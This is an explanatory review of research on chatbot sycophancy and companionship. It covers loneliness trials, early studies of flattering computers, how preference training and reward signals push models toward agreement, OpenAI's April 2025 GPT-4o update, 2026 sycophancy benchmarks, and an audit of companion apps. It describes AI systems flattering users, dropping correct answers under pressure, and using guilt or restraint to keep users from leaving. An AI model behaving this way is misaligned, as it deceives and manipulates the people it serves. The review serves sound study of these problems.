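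De Freitas also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion chatbot or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

### Liking and wanting

Worries about dependence often rest on a distinction that the addiction researchers Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson drew between wanting something and liking it. A smoker may crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial of whether chatbots can have a similar effect.

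Researchers made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. Replies from the warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions included jokes, claims of feelings and experiences, and expressions of interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version, and each person talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

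In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. They had tired slightly of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations, which the team used as a measure of wanting, rose by about 2 points a week in all groups and a little faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, while the warmest version put some people off.

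Wanting rose as liking fell, but the details make this less alarming. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. A little sadness then is normal, and it isn't the same as being unable to stop. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, but about a quarter would have shown this pattern if both ratings had drifted at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The difference was one more in every 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

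Warmer chatbots brought no detectable benefit to people's emotional or social health over the month of conversation. The estimates are precise enough that a difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so the results can't establish whether having one is better than having none. The researchers also followed 1,506 people who had only a single conversation, but they didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

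### Who becomes a heavy user

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly overall. Every group used the chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or a holiday.

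The most widely quoted result of this trial is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who broke up with a partner in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. Dependence was generally low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

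Self-selection can distort results in either direction. People who enjoy a companion keep using it and praise it, while people it harmed may have quit or may be the ones posting about it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a study of 16 young adults by Chen and Hiniker (2026), found that the same users reported both benefits and harms. They credited their AI partners with better well-being and new social skills, but also described the relationship as a drug they couldn't quit and felt less interested in dating people. Interviews like these can show what users experience, but not how common those experiences are.

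Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were most engaged with their companions at the end spent somewhat less time with people in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Companions may displace human company, or people who have become isolated may turn to companions. The findings fit both explanations because the researchers measured time with people, engagement and well-being in the same final survey. Allowing for earlier well-being makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nearly two thirds of the original users also dropped out before the final survey.

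### When people give up AI

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to stop for two weeks or only one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 services.

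The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Mood and general well-being did not clearly change.

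Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Most (84%) used it most often for productivity, and the number of minutes they spent on it each day made no difference to the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant that is always ready to help removes reasons to talk to other people. Some participants said that when they had no AI, they asked colleagues for ideas or relatives for recipes.

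The trial may also be biased. It included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so those who depended on it most may have refused. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have made an effort to see friends because they expected to have more free time. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the happiest people in the one-day group were the most likely to leave, the rest would make the group look lonelier than it was. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers.

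## Do people respond to machines as they do to people?

People often feel better after a computer compliments them, even when they know the compliment means nothing. It is less clear whether they respond to machines as strongly as they do to people, or whether a machine they like has much influence on their behavior. Researchers began testing these responses in the 1990s, when computers could display a compliment but couldn't hold a conversation.

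### A computer that flatters

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer. Miura and Nittono describe the procedure in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. Each person thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed the animal. If the guess was wrong, the person typed in a new question to improve the program.

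Two groups then saw compliments on their questions. The experimenters told one group that the compliments reflected the quality of their questions (sincere praise) and the other that the compliments had nothing to do with quality (flattery). A third group saw only generic feedback.

Compared with the third group, people who received flattery were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and thought more highly of the computer. People who received sincere praise responded in much the same way. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person.

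The experiment didn't include a human flatterer, so that conclusion depends on a comparison with older studies. With only about 14 people per group, it also couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about one standard deviation, so sincerity may have mattered more than the results suggest.

The results of later experiments are more consistent for mood than for liking. Miura and Nittono repeated the animal game with Japanese students and analysed results from 50 of them. Those who received praise felt calmer than the others, but they rated the computer about as friendly as students who saw no messages did (4.61 against 4.58 out of 7). Criticism lowered the rating to 3.69. In a quiz with 72 other students, praise had no clear effect on mood or liking. Some students found the praise hard to believe or even annoying, perhaps because they took it for sarcasm.

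Miura and Nittono also describe two earlier studies. In 2004, Johnson, Gardner and Wiles found that flattery put experienced computer users in a better mood and made them rate the computer's performance more highly, but didn't make them like it more. In 2008, Lee found that people liked and trusted a flattering computer more, but were no more likely to change their quiz answers when it suggested they were wrong.

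### Favours, imitation and exclusion

People may also return favours to a computer, as Fogg and Nass reported in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997). They gave 76 people a task in which a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half received very useful results and half received mediocre ones. A computer then asked them to compare colours, supposedly to help it match human vision. Half did this on the same computer as before and half on an identical one.

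People who had received useful information completed 11.0 comparisons on average if they stayed at the same computer, but 5.9 if they moved. Those who stayed also made fewer mistakes. After mediocre help, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation.

Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) could not replicate the result in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*. They gave students either useful or useless advice about surviving in a desert, then asked them to rank colours for the computer. Among the 54 students analysed, those given useful advice did not clearly rank more colours than those given useless advice. Unlike in the original study, nobody moved to a different computer. The researchers also excluded seven students who ranked far more colours than the rest, which could have hidden an effect if most of the seven had received useful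 advice.

Edward Jones included imitation among the ways to win someone over, and machines can imitate people too. In an experiment that Jarrett (2005) describes in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*, Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee had 69 students wear virtual reality helmets while an animated figure talked to them for just over three minutes about a campus security policy. The figure copied the head movements of half of the students after a four-second delay, and for the others it repeated the previous participant's movements. The students it copied rated it as more likeable and more persuasive than the others did.

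Eight students, nearly a quarter of those the figure copied, noticed the copying. The researchers left them out of the analysis, so the result applies only to people who don't notice.

People may respond to rejection by a machine as well as to acceptance. Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson tested this in *How low can you go?* (2004) with Cyberball, an on-screen game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. The researchers convinced some participants that a computer controlled the other players. When these participants stopped getting the ball, they reported lower belonging, control, self-esteem and sense of meaningful existence. The effect was about as large for participants who believed the other players were people. In a second study, exclusion still hurt participants who knew the players were only following instructions.

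Error management theory could explain this as oversensitivity to signs of exclusion. But someone who never gets the ball also has less control over the game, whether the other players are people or computers, so part of the effect may not be social.

### Rules, minds or designers

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these responses. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) argues that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without considering whether the rules make sense there. A compliment from a computer, for example, triggers habits they learned with people. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) offers an evolutionary argument that only living things behaved socially in ancestral environments, so people had no need to evolve a separate way of responding to machines that do. This is a mismatch argument, like the one about artificial approval.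 It predicts that a few simple cues will be enough to trigger social responses, and that experience with computers will make no difference.

People might instead attribute a mind to the machine, if only vaguely. If so, they should respond more strongly to more humanlike machines, and flattery should have little effect on anyone who is sure the computer has no opinion of them. Nass and Moon reject this explanation, and the animal game is hard to reconcile with it, since the players knew the compliments had nothing to do with their questions. But someone who says a computer has no mind may still imagine that it has one while using it.

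The remaining possibility is that people respond to the designer behind the machine, a concern Paul Dourish raised in a review of *The Media Equation*. If Ruth thinks of a compliment as coming from the programmers, she isn't making a mistake about machines. If this account were right, people would treat two computers running the same program alike. But in the colour experiment, they worked harder for the computer that had helped them than for another running the same program.

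Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people who respond socially to a computer are responding to its designers. All participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently. If people already had the programmers in mind, what they were told should have made no difference, so the result suggests that people normally respond to the computer itself.

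None of this shows that people treat machines exactly like people. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had participants exchange text with a computer program and led some to believe it was a person. Those participants made much more effort to establish a relationship than the others did. This effect of belief is hard to explain if social responses are entirely automatic. More plausibly, people respond automatically to some cues and then adjust their behaviour to what they believe about the other party.

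### Do people get used to it?

One of the best-known early findings was that people were polite to computers. In the original experiment, published in 1994, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants rated the computer more favourably when they gave their ratings on it than when they used another computer in the next room, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks for their opinion.

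Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this experiment as closely as possible (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"). The results were very different:

| Study | Participants compared | Rating on the same computer | Rating on another computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1994 | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication, 2022 data | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

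Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. In the early 1990s, even experienced users mostly used computers to write documents and emails, so a computer that seemed to talk to them was a novelty. If Heyselaar is right, people may eventually stop responding socially to chatbots too. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the idea some support, since people found warm chatbots less appealing over time.

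There are other explanations. The original study had only ten people per group, and small studies that report large effects often exaggerate them. Participants today may also assume that computers share data, and so might have been equally polite on both. The replication makes an effect as large as the original very unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. It also tested whether people are polite to a computer, not whether they enjoy its praise. The machine displayed fixed text that never used the word "I", whereas a chatbot that answers what Ruth has just written gives her many more social cues.

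Adding more of those cues does not always give a machine more influence. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they thought the AI was, the less often they changed their answers. In another, people judged moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant charges too little. They liked a humanlike voice agent better, but followed a robotic one more.

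Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. A machine that seems human may lose that advantage and may also provoke resentment. In a game where players chose whether to cooperate, people cooperated less over time with a humanlike agent, while their behaviour towards a robotic one stayed steady. In the remaining experiment, a driving simulation, people didn't consistently obey either kind of agent.

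### Does it help to know that the source is AI?

Lawmakers have proposed labels for AI-generated text, partly in the hope that readers will think about it more critically. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

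The arguments increased support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by only 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way, so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. Labels also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain these results. Older participants responded somewhat less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

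*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, reports more mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI rather than a person. In another, people thought an AI adviser less competent than a human one but were just as willing to use its advice. Gallegos and colleagues measured how far people's views moved, not which messages seemed persuasive. Their findings are compatible with these, since people may think less of a source and still be influenced by what it produces.

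It can be sensible to ignore the label on an argument, because good evidence for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it down. But the value of praise depends on who gives it, so the policy experiment can't settle how labels affect flattery or personal advice. Cheng and colleagues have, however, compared identical advice under human and AI labels. Ruth already knows that she is using a chatbot, so she would learn nothing new from a label. It might help her more to know that the chatbot tends to agree with its users.

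### Noticing, disliking and resisting

Users who know about this tendency may not recognise it in a particular reply. When they do, it may still influence them, whether or not they dislike it. Players of the animal game enjoyed the computer's compliments even though they knew the compliments were empty. Ruth could find a chatbot's praise embarrassing and still come away more certain that Helen was to blame.

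In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) studied all three responses by having 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots started with a balanced view and gradually moved towards the user's opinion, while the other two stayed balanced. In each pair, one was warm and enthusiastic and the other was neutral in tone.

Participants barely noticed the difference in sycophancy. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how far the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to theirs, they gave it 4.58 when it had and 4.01 when it hadn't. Some who did notice took the agreement as a compliment to their reasoning. One man thought the chatbot had agreed because he was "making good points".

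Whether people disliked the agreement depended on the chatbot's tone:

| Chatbot's tone | Authenticity if it agreed | Authenticity if it stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

A chatbot that was both warm and agreeable made some participants suspicious, and one compared it to a "yes man". A cooler chatbot seemed more sincere when it agreed, perhaps because it didn't appear to be trying to please. Participants who thought their chatbot was authentic also tended to trust it more, but they rated both in the same questionnaire, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. Agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in the replies (*d* of about 0.4).

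None of the chatbots had a clear effect on opinions about self-driving cars. A chatbot that agrees with someone gives them no reason to change their mind, so this result doesn't show that people resisted the sycophantic ones. Those chatbots could still have made people more certain of their opinions, which the experiment didn't measure.

People who use chatbots for months have more opportunity to notice sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users recognised stock phrases, such as praise for every question. Others tested the chatbot by proposing a business plan they knew was bad, rephrasing a question or comparing its answer with another chatbot's. One user became suspicious because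 the chatbot said they were right whenever they objected.

Some users who noticed the flattery skipped the compliments, told the chatbot to challenge them or worded questions to hide the answer they hoped for. Some switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with any chatbot. But others welcomed the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health, and some credited it with saving their lives. By the researchers' rough word counts, 10% of the discussions contained positive reactions and 9% contained serious concerns.

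People can also notice flattery too late. One user had been sure a project would succeed, then learned that the chatbot's encouragement was flattery and lost all motivation to continue. Many users believed the company had made the chatbot flattering on purpose to keep people using it. So people may think about a machine's designers when they look back, even if they usually respond to the machine itself while using it.

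These accounts can't show how often people notice sycophancy, because Noshin and colleagues searched for posts about it, and people who have never noticed it wouldn't post about it. People who skip over the compliments may also overestimate how well this protects them, because a reply can accept a one-sided story without containing any praise.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared what people thought of an assistant with how well it withstood pressure. They tested one language model with no instructions and with three different sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first and disagree politely when necessary, the mildly sycophantic version to be supportive and criticise gently, and the strongly sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of accuracy. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's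 answers to factual questions. In addition, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and 198 others used one for feedback on two emails.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions where the user's opinion changed | Discussions where the user's confidence fell | Words users added to emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 14.7 |
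| No special instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 8.8 |

People in the policy discussions found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. It averaged 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They also trusted it less than the version without special instructions. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions higher than the one without special instructions, perhaps because that one already agreed with users much of the time.

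These ratings did not predict the assistants' effects well. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. They were more likely to lose confidence with the objective version than with the one without special instructions, which may be good if they had been overconfident. In the email task, people added more text after feedback from the objective version than after feedback from the mildly sycophantic one. An automated grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails, although the task may have been too easy to reveal one.

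The objective version may have lost approval because of its tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. The participants never saw the factual test, so they didn't knowingly choose an assistant that abandons correct answers. They discussed matters of opinion, where it is hard to tell whether an assistant agrees because the user has a good point or because it would agree with anyone.

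## How do chatbots come to flatter and hold on to users?

People in Naveed and Fain's experiment rated the most accurate assistant lowest for respect. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings like these. If raters even slightly prefer agreement, a chatbot can learn to favor it without anyone planning it. Companies can also deliberately design chatbots to keep people talking, and users can't easily tell from a reply whether it reflects the raters' preferences or the company's intent.

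### How preference training works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a language model into ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Preference training gets those scores from human judgement. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. For example, the prompt might be Ruth's message about the piano. One answer tells her that anyone would have been angry, and the other asks who pays for the care home. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would choose. They then adjust the language model to make it more likely to give answers that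 the reward model scores highly.

Raters' choices show which answer they preferred but not why. They may have picked the answer that agreed with the user because it was better written, correct or pleasant to read.

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

Suppose, as an illustration, that the two answers to Ruth differ only in whether they agree with her, and that 55% of raters choose the agreeing one. Its reward is then higher by:

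ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

A language model that chased reward without limit might end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore penalise it for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of this training follows a standard rule:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

With a weak penalty, a narrow majority among raters can lead the chatbot to agree almost every time. Suppose the model gave each answer half the time before training. If β is 0.1, the reward gap makes the agreeing answer about 7.4 times as likely as the other, so the model gives it about 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so about 98% of the time. The model would give the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the rate at which raters chose it, only if β were 1.

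In practice, training rarely reaches the ideal result, and answers differ in accuracy, length and other ways. The example shows how a small bias could grow, but not whether raters have one.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, and found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. This preference became the standard explanation for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that many later papers repeated the explanation without testing it.

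Researchers found a weaker pattern in the training data. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, reported that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. A later version found slightly higher rates of it in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026).

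In that October 2026 paper, Bhattacharjee's team at Meta also checked whether the agreement that raters rewarded was deserved. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it, and separately judged whether the claim was sound. The team used the grader on three datasets: Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by people comparing chatbots online; HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer; and Community Alignment, for which people in five countries compared answers.

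| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, and ties were the most common result in every dataset. But without the ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These figures are close to the 55% in the illustration, so a weak preference could still have a large effect after training.

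Raters often strongly preferred agreeable answers when the user was right. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when the user made a valid factual claim, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 14 to 15 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. Agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic, but a reward model might still learn from these preferences to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

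The results are less reassuring for quarrels like Ruth's. On moral and interpersonal claims that reasonable people dispute, the gap was 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 14.7 in HH-RLHF. On invalid claims of this kind, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much raters favor agreement therefore seems to depend on who they are and what developers ask them to judge. The team did not train a model on the raters' choices, so it could not measure how much sycophancy they would produce.

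### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues took a more direct approach in November 2026. They tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives their average rates of social sycophancy on the ELEPHANT tests:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
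| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the increase came before preference training. The team also tested whether the models echoed users' opinions and whether they gave up correct answers when users objected. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase, 7.2 points, was in how often Tülu 3 echoed users' opinions. For OLMo 3, a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check raised the same measure by 11.7 points. Even before any fine-tuning, the models gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time when users objected.

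Part of the explanation may be that the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference comparisons. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers. Many of these answers involved invented personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased".

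These findings don't rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger chatbots wrote many of the example answers, and those chatbots had already gone through preference training. A small model could therefore pick up the preferences of people who never rated its answers. The developers of the larger chatbots keep their training methods secret, so Yang and colleagues could not test this. The three models are also much smaller than commercial assistants, which may respond differently to preference training.

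### AI graders and user profiles

Developers also use AI graders in place of human raters. A grader follows written instructions about what makes an answer good, and those instructions can reward sycophancy by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for each of 20 admirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness. Their request never mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

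The team then trained one small model with each set of instructions and another with instructions that favoured the opposite value. Models trained to embody the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposite values. The rate was higher for each of the 20 values than for its opposite. But the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results. The experiment shows that the problem can arise, but not how often it does in commercial products.

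Sycophancy can also increase after training, when a chatbot has information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before a message from that user. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The smallest increase was 0.3 points, in Claude 4.6 Opus, and the largest was 21.4, in GPT-4o Mini. Giving a model someone else's profile made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

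So if a chatbot has stored a note that Ruth is a devoted daughter who feels taken for granted, it may be more likely to take her side. The same note could also help it give her better advice. Real profiles are often incomplete or out of date, so their effect may differ from that of these invented ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company accidentally making its chatbot more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

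OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

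The two answers to Ruth can illustrate this. Suppose a signal for accuracy favours the answer about the care home by 0.25, slightly more than the 0.20 that agreement is worth. With β at 0.1, the model agrees with Ruth about 38% of the time. If a new signal halves the weight of accuracy, the model agrees about 68% of the time, although nobody has told it to flatter her. (OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.)

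OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were favourable. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

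By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised that there was a problem. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to announce even small updates.

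This account comes from the company itself, which called its explanation an early assessment. Still, the episode indicates that a company can make a model noticeably more sycophantic by changing the rewards later, even though Yang and colleagues found that small models learn most of their sycophancy before preference training. The trial also illustrates why users' approval is a poor safeguard, since measuring whether people like a chatbot cannot reveal that they like it for the wrong reasons.

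### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

Some older tests no longer find much sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran three simple kinds of test on four models, including whether they retract an answer when a user objects, and nearly all the sycophancy rates were zero. But one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the poster's framing half the time on a small sample of ELEPHANT's Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Models may have learned to resist obvious challenges without learning to question a one-sided story.

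Longer conversations reveal much more. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models that were current in September 2026. A simulated user sent each model five messages, such as requests for help with a complaint about a colleague, and adjusted the pressure based on the model's replies. An AI judge checked whether the model gave in without good reason, praised or blamed people more than the evidence supported, or made its real conclusion hard to find. Acknowledging the user's feelings did not count as sycophancy.

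Across 390 scenarios, Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate of the eight models, at 26.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 64.4%. Five of the models failed in roughly half of the scenarios or more. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%. About a third of the failures were severe, and 94% came after the first reply.

The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so these are not the rates that people meet in everyday use. They made two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. That model was also one of the eight, so its rate of 42.3% is probably too high compared with the others.

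Conlon and Schwardmann make a broader comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They built a chatbot for an experiment on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that the average model was about as sycophantic. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. But this comparison covers only first replies, and most of the failures that Pulipaka and colleagues found came later in the conversation.

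Developers can reduce sycophancy considerably with standing instructions. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 7.4% of the scenarios and GPT-6 Astra in 3.1%. But the replies became colder. In 110 separate scenarios that tested empathy, Gemini's failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, mostly because it ignored or misrepresented what users had said about themselves. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth brought Gemini's sycophancy down to 24.9% without making it colder. The researchers tuned those instructions to their own test, so they may work less well elsewhere.

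### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of the conversations in three collections, and goodbyes were more likely in longer conversations. A goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before it loses the user's attention.

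The researchers audited six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app. Two researchers classified the replies and agreed almost every time.

The share of replies that were manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

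The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one using a tactic from the audit. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a goodbye and a reply from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

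| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 60 |
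| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | – | 3% | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic. In the second experiment, the neutral reply was "Okay. That's all for now".)

Every tactic the researchers tested kept people longer. The most effective one added 82 seconds and about three messages. The researchers describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement, a ratio that is high because the comparison group hardly stayed at all. Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three quarters of them people repeated that they were going. Many did so politely, and one person offered to come back after eight that evening.

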